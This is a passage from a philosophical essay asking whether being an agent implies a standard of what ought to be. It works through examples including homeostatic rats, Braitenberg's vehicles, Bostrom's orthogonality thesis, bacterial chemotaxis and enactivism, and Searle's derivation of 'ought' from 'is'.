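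One might worry that such a rat would make itself thirsty for the pleasure of drinking. If it lets its water fall from 10 to 9 it loses 1, and it gains 1 when it drinks again. But the gain comes later, and if the rat discounts later rewards by a factor γ between 0 and 1 for each time step, the two together come to −1 + γ, a net loss. More generally, adding up the discounted rewards gives

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t \;=\; D(H_0)-(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t D(H_{t+1}).$$

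The rat can't change its starting drive $D(H_0)$, so it can collect more reward only by keeping its future drive small. Within the model, seeking reward and keeping the body stable are the same task, which makes the first step of the argument look natural for animals.

If the set point moves to (7, 6) and the rat stays as it was, the rat's drive drops from 5 to 0. It has had nothing to eat or drink, and its blood is as salty as before, but the gap is gone. The drink that earned 1 before would now earn −3, because it would take the rat 3 units away from its set point.

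Set points move in real bodies. In a fever, the body's target temperature rises, and a patient at a normal 37 degrees shivers until she reaches the new target. Her fever may well help her fight the infection. Old people, however, often don't feel thirsty enough to drink the water they need. Nobody could tell the helpful change from the harmful one by measuring the gap, because the formula takes the set point as an input. A physiologist who wanted to know whether (10, 10) or (7, 6) was better for rats would have to find out what happens to rats at each. The word "optimal" in the definition of stress assumes an answer to that question.

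The formula also rests on an assumption about how much each need counts. At (7, 6) eating earns more reward than drinking, so a rat that can do only one does best to eat. If each unit of water counts double, the shortfalls become 6 and 4, and drinking earns about 3.2 against 1.2 for eating. The rat now does best to drink, although its body and set point are unchanged.

Ferreira (2026) makes a similar point about digital assistants in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, a theoretical paper from the company Wyrde AI. He argues that feedback can explain how a system pursues an active target, but not which of several possible targets should matter now. His example is an assistant that receives an urgent warning from its user's work, some family messages about a school event, and an alert that the user has not moved for hours. The warning comes first, unless one of the messages is that a child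 is on the way to hospital. The rat's formula does rank its needs, so feedback models are slightly less limited here than Ferreira suggests, though somebody, or natural selection, has to supply the weights.

### Agents without a set point

Even as a claim about targets, the first step may not hold for *every* intelligent agent. In *Vehicles* (1984), the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg described a series of imaginary toy cars. One has a light sensor and a motor on each side, and each sensor is wired to the motor on the opposite side. If there is a lamp on the left, the left sensor receives more light, the right wheel turns faster, and the car swings towards the lamp. As it gets closer, both wheels speed up and it charges. An onlooker would think it hated the lamp. But the car contains no record of where the lamp should be in relation to it, and no part that compares such a record with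 the present scene.

The onlooker can find a gap by treating the difference in light between the two sensors as an error and zero as the target. This is harder with an even simpler vehicle, which has one sensor and one motor and runs faster where it is warm and slower where it is cold. It doesn't steer, but its changes in speed mean it tends to spend most of its time in cold places, much as a target-seeker would.

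Agents that maximise expected utility are at the other end of the range. Such an agent gives each outcome a number, averages the numbers for each option, weighted by probability, and picks the option with the highest average. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that anyone whose preferences among gambles are consistent in certain ways behaves as if using such numbers. But the zero point and the unit are arbitrary, as they are on a temperature scale, so no number marks how things should be. An agent that gives no drink 0, tea 1 and coffee 3 will make the same choices as one that gives them −50, −40 and −20.

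Doctor and colleagues count negative reward as one counterpart of stress in a machine. Suppose a program collects rewards between −10 and 0 in a task that never ends, and discounts later ones. If its programmer adds 10 to every reward, the total for every strategy rises by the same amount, so the best strategy stays the same. But no reward is negative any more. If negative reward were stress, adding 10 would remove it without changing what the program does, which is awkward for their account.

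The obvious repair is to measure the gap from the top of the scale instead of from zero. If the best possible outcome has utility *M*, an agent that maximises average utility also minimises its average distance from *M*, so it counts as closing a gap. This works whenever there is a best outcome, but it fails for an agent whose utility is the number of pounds in its account. For any sum there is a larger one, so the agent always has more to do even though there is no state of the world that, for it, should be the case.

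Curiosity raises a different problem. Machine learning researchers have built agents that earn reward when their predictions are wrong, which drives them into parts of a maze or video game that they cannot yet predict. These agents seek out error, whereas a thermostat reduces it. They can get stuck in front of a screen of random static because they can never learn to predict it. A defender could say that the agent's target is to be surprised, so a dull room leaves a gap. That description is possible, but it counts having no errors to correct as a gap.

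### How strictly to read the first step

On a strict reading, an agent has a record of how things are and another of how they are to be, and the difference between them drives what it does. The rat in the model meets this condition, but Braitenberg's vehicles and the miser do not, so the claim does not hold for every agent.

On a loose reading, an agent responds to a gap if someone *can understand* it as closing one. The charging car then passes, and so does almost anything else. A soap bubble settles into the shape with the least surface for the air it holds, so one can say that it responds to having too much surface. The loose reading therefore proves little, and it also undermines the second step. If the gap is only one way of describing the agent, people *can* say what the agent is without mentioning what should be, for example by listing its wires.

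James's test suggests a reading between these, in which an agent responds to a gap if it keeps finding its way to the same end as circumstances change. This is probably the most useful version, and it fits people, dogs and torpedoes. But responding in this sense comes in degrees, and the test identifies only a target, which even a torpedo has.

Someone might reply that the search for set points is a mistake, because choice alone creates the gap between what is and what should be. Choosing means preferring one thing to another, so anyone who chooses must be comparing the present state of things with a better one, as the miser does with every pound.

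The reply is nearly right, but it misdescribes the comparison. A man on the roof of a burning house may have to choose between jumping onto the lawn and jumping onto the shed. Neither is better than his present state, in which he has no broken bones, and he compares the jumps with each other. The defender can answer this case by saying that the man compares each jump with what will happen if he does nothing. But a man in a deckchair may consider going for a swim, decide that he is better off where he is, and stay. He has made a choice without finding a gap between how things are and how he would like them to be.

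Choosing agents do seem to share a *ranking* of their options, which is enough to make a modest kind of mistake possible. Someone who prefers coffee to tea, can have either for free, and takes the tea through inattention has gone wrong by her own standard. This gives the third step of the argument some support, since the standard is hers and not a householder's. But as with the shopping list, such a standard need not give anyone a good reason to meet it.

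### Can intelligence go with any goal?

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defends the "orthogonality thesis", which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, and Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. He sees nothing paradoxical in a superhuman machine whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on a particular island, or to calculate the digits of pi for ever.

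The thesis includes "more or less" because a very simple agent can't have a goal too complicated for it to represent, and an agent that wanted above all to be stupid would not stay clever for long. The thesis is about what is possible, so it does not predict what goals the machines people build will have.

The main objection is that real intelligence includes thinking about one's goals as well as one's means. A mind able to outdo every mathematician could surely ask whether counting sand was worth doing, and might notice if nothing made it worthwhile. Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon make a version of this objection in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2022). They argue that people who fear a superintelligent machine assume it has general intelligence when they explain its power, but only skill at finding means when they explain why its goals could be so foolish.

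Bostrom's side can grant that the machine would ask the question but doubt that the answer would change its goal. If it judges its options by how much sand each leads it to count, giving up counting ranks very low. Reflection would change its mind only if there were reasons that did not come from its existing goals, and if a good enough thinker would both find them and be moved by them. Many philosophers accept that there are such reasons, but it is much harder to show that no intelligent agent could recognise them and remain indifferent. Bostrom can also fall back on his definition, because even if an indifferent machine were not fully *rational*, it could be just as good at achieving its goals.

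If the orthogonality thesis is true, the first step of the 2023 argument may show that an agent has a "should", but not what it is. It could be the relief of all suffering or a complete count of the sand. If the thesis is false because clever agents discover what is worth doing, there would be a remarkable link between intelligence and ethics. But the link would come from truths about what is worth doing rather than from the gap between what is and what should be, since the sand-counter had a gap between the actual and the desired count all along and it gave the agent no reason to stop.

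### Whose goals?

The sand-counter, like the thermostat, has its goal only because somebody built it that way. Sims (2022), in *Self-Concern Across Scales*, takes up Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio's question about intelligent machines, "*Whose goals?*" Suppose a robot's vision system does its designers' task well, recognising threatening dogs 99 per cent of the time, but the robot does nothing to keep away from them. Sims thinks the robot lacks self-concern, which he considers basic to intelligence. Self-concern is a system's tendency to respond to disturbances by bringing about states compatible with its continued self-maintenance. Bacteria have it, and it requires no feelings or self-awareness.

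Sims describes features that he thinks living things need for self-concern to arise, though he doesn't claim they are enough. An organism controls the flow of energy into and out of itself. It seeks out resources and uses them to rebuild its parts, which constantly wear out. Its outer surfaces carry information about the world and its own condition at the same time, as skin does when friction damages it. Its parts share a common fate, since each helps to maintain the whole and depends on it for its own upkeep.

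A thermostat has none of this. It uses electricity but does nothing to secure it, its sensor measures the room's temperature but not the wear on its own switch, and its dial would stay intact if the rest of the device were destroyed. If the room freezes, the householder suffers, not the thermostat. Even the torpedo, the model case of 1943, destroys itself when it reaches its target.

Some machines are harder to classify, such as a robot vacuum cleaner that tracks its battery and returns to its dock before the charge runs out. On Sims's account it would still fall short, because it doesn't make or renew the parts it runs on. He sees more promise in robots with soft bodies that can sense damage, and in robots powered by living microbes. He thinks people should wait until an artificial metabolism exists before deciding whether it would be enough, since deciding now may only reveal a prejudice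 in favour of biology.

Self-concern lets us criticise a target, which the drive formula did not. When the rat's set point moved to (7, 6), its gap closed, but if rats at that level dry out and die, the new set point is bad for the rat's self-maintenance. This standard also seems to belong to the rat rather than to any designer, as the third step of the argument requires.

The definition is still ambiguous. Sims says that self-concern depends on comparing the system's own states with "encoded optimal states", but he also ties it to states that keep the system going. These differ in the rat with the altered set point, which dies because it keeps returning to the state its body encodes. In healthy animals they mostly coincide, presumably because animals in which they didn't left few descendants. That explains why animals tend to want what keeps them alive, but it doesn't establish whether an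 animal or a person who wants something else is wrong to want it.

People often try to bring about something other than their own survival. A mother who runs back into a burning house for her child is responding to a gap between what is and what should be, and may do so with great intelligence, but her goal is not to keep herself alive. Sims allows for such cases to some extent, because he places self-concern below the level of beliefs and desires and accepts that it can diverge from what a person is concerned about. The mother's cells will keep repairing themselves for as long as they can, but that doesn't settle whether she ought to turn back.

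## A bacterium swimming toward sugar

*Escherichia coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, is a good test of the second and third steps of the argument because it never has to choose between its own survival and a child in a burning house, and because it has no maker, so any standard it has to meet did not come from a designer. The second step is that describing an agent means saying what should be for it, and the third is that this standard belongs to the agent's own nature. A sceptic would say that the cell is only chemistry and that any "should" comes from the person observing it.

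### Four seconds of memory

E. coli swims by turning its flagella, thin filaments with a rotary motor at the base of each. According to *A Minimal Model of Metabolism-Based Chemotaxis* (Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo, 2010), the cell "runs" in a nearly straight line when the motors turn counter-clockwise and "tumbles" when they turn clockwise, which leaves it pointing in a more or less random direction. In tracking data from 1972 that Lecuit reproduces in his lecture slides, *Cellular Motility*, one cell made 26 runs in about 30 seconds. Its average speed was 21 thousandths of a millimetre per second, or roughly ten times its own length every second.

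The cell keeps swimming for longer when it happens to be heading towards sugar, though it can't steer that way. According to *Temporal comparisons in bacterial chemotaxis*, it weights what it met in the past second positively and what it met in the three seconds before that negatively, and responds to the difference. Suppose it meets 10, 11, 12 and 13 units of sugar in four successive seconds. Using simple averages, the difference is 13 minus 11, or +2, which makes a tumble less likely. If the cell had swum the other way and met 13, 12, 11 and 10, the difference would be −2 and it would probably tumble sooner. Over many runs, this carries it towards the sugar.

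A bacterium compares the sugar around it with the sugar that was around it a moment ago. It registers whether things are improving, but has no record of how much sugar would be enough. Doctor and colleagues, however, describe its gap as the difference between the sugar around it and the sugar it needs. The cell does tend to return to a resting rate of tumbling after a change. *Julius Adler* (2025), the National Academy of Sciences' biographical memoir of the biochemist, explains that the cell adjusts by adding chemical tags, called methyl groups, to its receptors and removing them. Because the cell can settle back to its resting rate in thin broth as well as in rich broth, this adjustment seems to be a way of keeping the detector sensitive rather than a goal.

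E. coli still has a target by William James's test, because it reaches the sugar from many starting points even though its own tumbles knock it off course. It is not yet clear whether it has anything more than a target.

### From self-production to better and worse

Kant thought that an organism looks purposive because its parts produce and maintain one another, but that people can only judge it *as if* it had purposes. In *Life after Kant*, Weber and Varela (2002) argue that an organism's purpose is a real biological feature, inseparable from the process by which the organism establishes its own identity. They start from autopoiesis, or self-production. A cell turns molecules from outside into its own enzymes, motors and membrane, and the membrane keeps the enzymes close enough together to go on making membrane. The cell thereby sets itself apart from its surroundings, which now affect whether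 it lasts. A chemist listing the molecules in a drop of water would list sugar but not food, because sugar is food only for something that can live on it. Enactivists use the term "sense-making" for a cell's way of dealing with its surroundings as good or bad for its survival.

Sugar is food only in relation to an organism that can eat it, but that alone doesn't show that a bacterium has purposes. Water is corrosive only in relation to something it can corrode, such as a nail, and a nail has no purposes. The argument therefore depends on the fact that a bacterium, unlike a nail, produces itself.

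But self-production is all or nothing. A cell is alive as long as its reactions keep rebuilding the network, and dead when they stop. A diver with two minutes of air left is as alive as one with an hour's worth, so if being alive were the only standard, both would be doing equally well. Ezequiel Di Paolo pointed out this problem in *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency* (2005) and added another property, adaptivity. An adaptive system can register whether it is drifting towards or away from the limits of survival while it is still well within them, and it acts to avoid crossing them. With adaptivity, the theory can distinguish better from worse conditions as well as life from death. Di Paolo and Thompson (2012) call later developments of this sort extensions of the original theory, and "perhaps even departures" from it.

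In 2009 Xabier Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde put these ideas into a definition of agency with three conditions:

- **Individuality:** the system marks itself off from its surroundings through its own activity.
- **Asymmetry:** the system is the source of its dealings with the environment, and does not merely undergo them.
- **Normativity:** the system acts according to a goal or norm, at which it can succeed or fail.

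In *The only wrong cell is the dead one*, Heras-Escribano, Noble and de Pinedo illustrate the asymmetry condition with a leaf in the wind. The leaf fails the condition because its weight and the force of the wind contribute equally to its path. E. coli seems to meet all three conditions, since it builds its own membrane, powers its own motors and changes course when the sugar runs low. The torpedo of 1943 has a target and an engine, but its activity does not produce the torpedo itself.

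Matteo Mossio, Cristian Saborido and Alvaro Moreno published a related account of biological function in the same year. On their organisational account, a part has a function if it helps to maintain an organisation that produces and maintains the part. The flagellar motor takes the cell to sugar, which gives the cell the energy and materials to build and run motors. A candle flame also maintains itself, because its heat melts and vaporises the wax that feeds it. Mossio, Saborido and Moreno exclude the flame by requiring that the organisation have distinct parts that contribute in different ways.

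### Swimming to food it cannot eat

When Adler began his work, many biologists believed that bacteria detect a chemical by the energy they get from it. If so, a cell could be attracted only to what was already feeding it, and its target and its welfare would be hard to separate. Adler's *Chemoreceptors in Bacteria* (1969) showed that cells can also be attracted to chemicals that don't feed them.

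He filled a very thin glass tube with a solution of the chemical he was testing, pushed it into a drop of water full of bacteria, and waited an hour. Then he spread the contents on a plate and counted the colonies the next day. About 194,000 bacteria swam into a tube of serine, an amino acid. E. coli converts serine into pyruvate and can burn pyruvate readily, yet pyruvate attracted none. A chemical can therefore be useful to the cell without attracting it.

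The opposite case, in which bacteria swim towards a sugar they cannot use, matters more here. Adler tested two mutant strains that could not use galactose. One had a fault in each of the genes for the three enzymes needed to break it down, and the other lacked those genes altogether. Both swam strongly towards it. He concluded that the cells detect the chemical itself, through receptors, and that metabolising it is "neither required, nor sufficient" for attraction.

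So the mutant reaches its target but doesn't benefit from it. If the only sugar it could use lay in the other direction, it might starve on the way to the galactose. This is a problem for the enactive argument, because chemotaxis (movement guided by chemicals) looks like a perfect case of adaptivity. The cell does register a trend and respond to it, but the trend is in galactose, not in its own chances of survival. In an ordinary cell the two usually rise together, but the mutant swims the same way even though galactose doesn't improve its chances.

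Adler's conclusion doesn't hold for all bacteria, or even for everything *E. coli* does. Egbert and colleagues describe another species, *Azospirillum brasilense*, which ignores chemicals that resemble its foods but that it can't use. If an experimenter blocks its use of one food, it stops swimming towards that food but still swims towards the others. In *E. coli*, swimming towards oxygen depends on metabolism. A later group also found that *E. coli* is attracted to glycerol, which Adler had reported as nourishing but unattractive.

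Egbert and his co-authors, two of whom had helped write the 2009 definition of agency, also simulated a cell with no sensors at all. Its probability of tumbling rises with the concentration of a substance that its metabolism produces, so it roams when badly fed and mostly tumbles on the spot when well fed. It would not stay near a sugar it couldn't use. This simulated cell responds to its own condition, which is much closer to what Di Paolo had in mind. The link between target and welfare can therefore be tight in some cells and loose in others.

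### Which standard has the mutant failed?

The mutant succeeded by the standard of its target, since it reached the galactose, but it did badly by the standard of self-maintenance, because the swim used up energy and brought in nothing to help it survive.

It is harder to say that any *part* of the cell has malfunctioned. On the organisational account, a part's function is what it contributes to the organisation that maintains it. This cell's galactose receptor contributes nothing by leading the cell to galactose, so the receptor seems to have no such function to fail at. The same problem arises for a heart that can no longer pump. A defender of the account could say that the receptor should do what it does in properly organised cells of this kind, but then the standard no longer comes only from the cell in the tube.

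As Pelland explains, the philosopher Ruth Millikan instead derives norms for living things from their biological purposes, which evolution has set. Roughly, a part's purpose is whatever its predecessors did that explains why such parts still exist. Galactose receptors presumably persisted because they led cells to sugar they could use. The mutant's receptor still detects galactose perfectly, but it doesn't fulfill its purpose because the cell lacks the enzymes to use the sugar. This seems the right diagnosis, since the mutant's problem is digesting galactose rather than detecting it.

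Some evidence from another bacterium, *Pseudomonas putida*, fits Millikan's view. *Metabolic Value Chemoattractants Are Preferentially Recognized at Broad Ligand Range Chemoreceptor* compares how tightly one receptor binds fifteen closely related compounds, only one of which the bacterium can grow on. The usable compound binds at a concentration of about 7 micromolar, against an average of 63 for the others (a lower figure means tighter binding). Yet the receptor also responds to compounds that don't support growth. This is roughly what we would expect if natural selection had shaped the receptor to detect food, but similar compounds could still trigger it. The evidence comes from only one receptor, though, and the tighter binding could have other causes.

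The two answers often agree, but not always. Suppose a chemist built a cell from scratch that was identical to an E. coli, atom for atom. It would have no ancestors, so on Millikan's view its receptors would have no purposes, though it would starve without sugar as quickly as any other cell. Some strains of E. coli make a toxin against rival bacteria and burst to release it. The burst can help their relatives, which are immune to the toxin, so natural selection may well have favoured it, even though it destroys the cell. Ordinary division is also a little odd as a form of self-maintenance, because one self-maintaining unity becomes two. In Adler's experiments the cells divided every one to three hours, depending on their food.

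Neither standard comes from a designer or an observer, which counts somewhat against the sceptic. But the third step needs a standard that belongs to the agent, and the bursting cell shows that natural selection can favour what is disastrous for the agent. Self-maintenance is a better candidate for the cell's own good, but a cell that is doing badly by this standard has not necessarily made a mistake.

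### Can a living cell be wrong?

Heras-Escribano and colleagues think a cell can't make mistakes. They accept that its behaviour is goal-directed and can succeed or fail, but deny that failing makes it *incorrect*. Their title suggests a short argument for this. A norm should leave room for error while it is in force. But a living cell is always meeting the standard of viability, and once it stops meeting it, there is no cell left to be in error.

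Adaptivity gives enactivists a good reply to that argument. A cell swimming away from its last food is getting closer to death, and is worse off for it well before it dies. But this shows only that the cell is *worse off*, and the critics want to know what makes it *wrong*. They argue that if a cell only follows its dispositions, nobody can distinguish a failure of its behaviour from bad luck in a hostile environment. If Adler puts a useless look-alike in the tube and the cell swims toward it, measuring how near the cell is to death won't tell us whether it made an error or was simply tricked. Knowing what its receptors are for might help, but then enactivists also need an account of function, with the difficulties already described.

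Adaptivity also leaves many states unranked. Barrett notes that enactive norms, as most precisely defined, are "purely proscriptive". They count against states that depart from viability but don't rank the others. By these norms, a cell that swims from good broth to richer broth gains nothing if it is equally safe in both.

Mojica, in *The enactive naturalization of normativity*, offers a different repair by separating the agent's point of view from the external criteria for judging what it does. A self-maintaining system sets these criteria, but that system need not be the agent. For instance, a white blood cell that dies fighting an infection may have done well by the criteria of the body it belongs to. A living cell can then be wrong, because its point of view can differ from the criteria. But this also weakens the connection that the third step needs, because the criteria may belong to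 something other than the agent.

The critics' longer argument is about correction. They imagine Manolo, a heavy smoker who is disposed to light a cigarette whenever he sees one. His doctor warns him of lung disease, and he stops himself, although the urge remains. On their view, the norm holds the disposition back, and it has to come from outside him. They then borrow an example from Wittgenstein, in which a pupil who has learned to add 2 reaches 1000 and continues with 1004. The pupil insists that he is going on as before, and by his own reading of the rule he is. If that reading settled the matter, whatever seemed right to him would be right, and there would be no difference between following the rule and breaking it. They conclude that norms need a community that can correct its members, and that bacteria have no such community.

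This may be true of rules like those of arithmetic, but it is much less convincing about Manolo's lungs. If he were alone on an island with a crate of cigarettes and had never met a doctor, smoking would damage his lungs just as quickly and be just as bad for him. Evidently, something can be bad for a person even when nobody is there to correct him. If that is true of Manolo, then not having anyone to correct it can't be what prevents things from being bad for a cell.

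Millikan goes further and thinks there can be mistakes without a community too. Her example is the male hoverfly, which darts to intercept passing females. If he darts after a thrown pebble, he has failed to do what the dart is for, even though no other fly will correct him. Heras-Escribano and colleagues would presumably call this a failure but not an error. The disagreement is mostly about which failures the word "norm" should apply to. The third step doesn't need the word, as long as things really can go better or worse for the agent.

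### Objectives from outside

Two recent papers contrast organisms with machines to argue that today's machines have no standard of this kind. Veloz (2025), in *Toward aitiopoietic cognition*, argues that an organism's goals arise from its need to keep itself in existence, while people give a machine learning system its objective from outside. The machine's physical survival doesn't depend on meeting that objective. Training changes the numbers it computes with but not its chips. Soto and Sonnenschein (2025), in *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?*, hold that a machine's apparent agency belongs to the people who made it. They also ask whether the machine or its maker would judge the success of its actions.

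However, the origin of an objective can't be what matters most. Shepherds bred the urge to herd into sheepdogs, and it is still the dog's urge. Biologists have put laboratory-made genomes into bacteria, and the resulting cells can starve like any others. The stronger contrast is in what happens when the system fails. A chess program that loses every game runs exactly as before, whereas a starving cell is running out of the means to rebuild itself. A company might delete the program for losing, but a farmer might also scrap a blunt plough, and we wouldn't say things had gone badly for the plough.

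If this is the difference, a machine that had to rebuild itself might have such a standard. Veloz regards that as a research programme and points to xenobots, small moving bodies that researchers have built from frog cells. Soto and Sonnenschein are more doubtful because they think what an organism does is inseparable from its particular materials. Living things do depend on their materials, but that doesn't show that no other materials would work.

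The bacterium therefore gives the third step some support, since it has a standard of welfare that no designer or observer set. But many philosophers think that only creatures with feelings have a good of their own, and they would say that starvation destroys a bacterium without being bad *for* it. Even if they are mistaken and the E. coli in a contaminated well are flourishing, it would be strange to say that someone who drinks from the well has a reason not to boil the water first, although boiling it harms the bacteria as much as anything could.

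## Searle's promise and the step from is to ought

Nobody has to spare the bacteria in the well, even if boiling the water is bad for them. So a standard can belong to an agent, as the third step requires, without supplying the authoritative reason in the fourth. Logical entailment would be the most direct link between the two. If the facts about the woman at her desk entailed that the room ought to be warm, no further premise would be needed.

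Most philosophers think an "ought" can't be derived from an "is", and they usually cite a paragraph in David Hume's *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739). Hume complains that writers on morality begin by proving that God exists or making observations about human affairs, then suddenly switch from "is" to "ought". The change is easy to miss, but "ought" expresses a new relation. He wants them to explain how they could deduce this relation from others that are entirely different, which to him "seems altogether inconceivable".

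Some readers think Hume is only asking for an explanation, which he later provides. Others think he is denying that an "ought" can be validly deduced from an "is", a claim now known as "Hume's Law". Pigden, in *Hume on Is and Ought*, defends a narrow version of this second reading, based on where Hume's paragraph appears. It ends a section in which Hume argues that reason alone cannot discover moral distinctions. By then Hume believes he has shown that no substantive moral truth is self-evident. Someone might still hope to deduce moral truths from self-evident truths of another kind. To rule this out, Hume needs only the claim that *logic alone* never leads from "is" to "ought".

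"Logic alone" is a strict condition. If Fritz is a bachelor, he has no wife, but this follows from the meaning of "bachelor" and not from the form of the argument. Pigden points out that "Obama is a Democrat, so Obama has no trousers" has the same form. The argument about Fritz becomes logically valid once we add the premise that no bachelor has a wife, which is true by definition. Pigden thinks Hume relied on definitions like this in his own ethics. Hume defined a virtue as a quality that gives a spectator a pleasing sentiment of approval. Given that definition, conclusions about virtue would follow from facts about what people approve of. The "ought" in the five-step argument might likewise follow with the help of a definition, even if logic alone is not enough.

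### Jones's five dollars

The best-known attempt of this kind is by the American philosopher John Searle. Searle (1964), in *How to Derive "Ought" from "Is"*, starts with a man's words and ends with what he ought to do:

1. Jones says, "I hereby promise to pay you, Smith, five dollars."
2. So Jones has promised to pay Smith five dollars.
3. So he has placed himself under an obligation to pay.
4. So he is under an obligation to pay.
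5. So he ought to pay.

Line 2 follows from line 1 only under certain conditions. For example, Smith must be there to hear, both men must speak English, and Jones must not be joking, hypnotised or acting in a play. These are all matters of fact. Searle thinks line 3 then follows by definition, because to promise is to place oneself under an obligation. If Jones had said only that he intended to pay, he would have committed himself to much less.

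The last two steps hold only if other things are equal. Smith might let Jones off, or Jones might need the money for something far more urgent. Searle considers it tautological that, if nothing like that has happened, someone who has undertaken an obligation is under one, and that people ought to do what they are obliged to do. He also stresses that the "ought" in line 5 is categorical, so Jones ought to pay whether or not paying would get him anything he wants.

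Thomson and Thomson (1964), in *How Not to Derive "Ought" from "Is"*, attacked these last two steps. Suppose Jones's last five dollars would buy medicine for a sick child. Saying that other things are equal seems to mean partly that nothing like the child's need makes it false that Jones ought to pay. But that is already a claim about what he ought to do, so Searle has included a moral premise among the facts.

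Searle anticipated this worry. He thought other things are equal as long as nobody actually has a reason to offer on the other side, and that checking this need not involve evaluation. If that reply fails, he can move the proviso into the conclusion, so that line 5 becomes "other things being equal, Jones ought to pay". Pigden agrees that this fallback would be enough if the rest of the derivation worked, since many genuine moral claims are conditional.

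### Promises and duels

The Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare raised the more damaging objection in *The Promising Game* (1964), arguing that the derivation works only for people who accept the rules of promising. Pigden restates this without Hare's own theory of moral language. If "people ought to keep their promises, other things being equal" were true by definition, nobody could deny it without misunderstanding the words. But the radical philosopher William Godwin did deny it, in 1793. He thought that what a person promises to do is nearly always right or wrong already, and that promising doesn't change whether the person ought to do it. His view is eccentric, but he plainly knew what a promise was, so the principle isn't true by definition.

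Searle defended his argument by distinguishing questions asked inside an institution from questions asked about it. Inside the institution of promising, he thought, "Ought one to keep one's promises?" is as empty as "Are triangles three-sided?" Whether people ought to have such an institution is a different question, and he suspected that his critics had confused the two.

Searle also considered an anthropologist who studies the English-speaking peoples from outside. She could state all five lines and mean only that Jones did "what they call promising" and that, *according to them*, he ought to pay. Searle admitted that this version contains no evaluation. But he replied that he meant his own lines literally, and that a parallel argument without evaluation doesn't show that the literal one fails.

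That is true, but it leaves a difficulty about the word "promised". If the anthropologist can use it, line 2 describes what Jones did under certain rules, and line 5 should state only what he ought to do under those rules. If only someone who accepts that promises bind can use the word, then line 2 does lead to a real "ought". But then the facts in line 1 are not enough to establish line 2, because Godwin could accept them all and still refuse to say that Jones had bound himself to anything.

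Most of us keep our promises, so we easily overlook the words "under those rules". Pigden therefore uses duelling, an institution that has died out. Lord Winchilsea publicly accused the Duke of Wellington, then Prime Minister, of plotting to bring in Catholicism under a show of Protestant zeal, and would not apologise. Wellington challenged him to a duel, at which Winchilsea fired into the air and then apologised. Under the rules of duelling, a gentleman in Winchilsea's position ought either to apologise or to fight. Anyone who doubted this would not understand duelling. But many people at the time understood it and could still think duels barbaric without contradicting themselves, as they did.

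In a later book, Searle answered that obligations require consent, so a challenge could not oblige Winchilsea to do anything. Pigden's counterexample is Orestes, in Greek legend, who was obliged to avenge his father and not to kill his mother, and had agreed to neither. Even if Searle were right about consent, the duel would still be a problem for him. If Winchilsea had accepted the challenge in writing and sworn to shoot straight, he would have consented to everything, but it would be very odd to conclude that he ought to aim at the Prime Minister.

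Orders raise the same problem. In *How to Get a Norm from a Speech Act*, Langton (2015) compares Jones's promise with a master's order to a slave. Given the speaker's authority, each creates a new "ought", and she stresses that such norms can be bad as well as good. According to the rules of slavery, the slave now ought to obey. He may also be wise to obey if he fears the whip, but the order has not given him a moral duty.

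Jones probably *should* pay, but we think so because we also believe that people generally ought to keep their promises, a sensible moral principle so familiar that we hardly notice using it. Constitutivists would add that nobody can opt out of agency, as they can with duelling, but they have to argue for that separately.

### According to the governor

The same qualification applies to a single agent's goals. Suppose a prison governor thinks a certain prisoner should be kept cold. One night he finds that the cell has warmed to 18 degrees, so he opens the shutters to let in the frost. He has responded to a gap between how he registers the cell as being and how, for him, it should be. To explain what he was doing, we have to mention the cold cell he was trying to bring about, and the standard is his own. He therefore fits the first three steps as well as the woman who shut her window does.

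The governor represents a freezing cell as what should be, so the cell should be freezing *according to the governor*. If we could drop that qualifier, we would have shown that a man ought to freeze. We could also show the opposite, because the prisoner is an agent too and represents a warm cell as what should be.

A defender might accept both conclusions in a weaker form and say that the governor has *some* reason to open the shutters, but the prisoner's suffering easily outweighs it. Reasons often compete like this. But representing a state as what ought to be does not make it so, even slightly, just as with desire on Lauria's account.

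As Pigden notes, "X believes that" works in the same way in logic, because "X believes that P" does not imply P. Since "X knows that P" does imply P, Witkowski and colleagues could choose a verb like "know" and say that every agent responds to a mismatch it *knows* to exist between what is and what should be. An "ought" would then follow, but only because the premise already contained one, and the premise would be false of the governor.

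Max Black, in *The Gap Between "Is" and "Should"* (1964), offered a derivation that seems to suit agents with targets better than Searle's does. The chess player Fischer wants to checkmate Botvinnik, and the only way to do it is to move his queen, so Fischer should move his queen. This sounds right, partly because nothing else is at stake in the game. But the same reasoning applies to the governor, who wants the cell to freeze and can achieve that only by opening the shutters. We might tell him he should open them, as we might tell a burglar he should try the back door, without thinking he has any good reason to do it.

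A goal may be like a promise that an agent makes to itself, in which case setting the goal is an act of commitment, as promising was for Jones. But such a promise would bind the agent only for as long as the agent wanted it to, because the person who receives a promise can cancel it. Smith can release Jones whenever he likes, and if the woman has promised herself a warm room, she can release herself in the same way.

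### Tea and New Zealanders

All these derivations fail because they are missing a premise, which suggests that Hume's Law is true. But in 1960 the New Zealand logician Arthur Prior seemed to refute it using almost no ethics.

Suppose tea-drinking is common in England. It follows that either tea-drinking is common in England or all New Zealanders ought to be shot, because "either A or B" is true whenever A is. Now take as premises that "either-or" sentence and the claim that tea-drinking is *not* common in England. Together, they entail that all New Zealanders ought to be shot.

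If the "either-or" sentence is moral, we have deduced a moral conclusion from a fact about tea. If it isn't, we have deduced from two non-moral premises that all New Zealanders ought to be shot. Either way, Hume's Law seems to be false.

Something seems wrong with the argument from the popularity of tea. The claim that all New Zealanders ought to be shot is idle in it, meaning that we could replace the claim with "all New Zealanders are hedgehogs" and the argument would be just as valid. Pigden used this point in 1989 to repair Hume's Law. In his version, a word that appears in the conclusion of a valid argument but not in its premises must be idle in the same way. His proof doesn't cover words that belong to logic itself, however, and some logicians treat "ought" as one of these.

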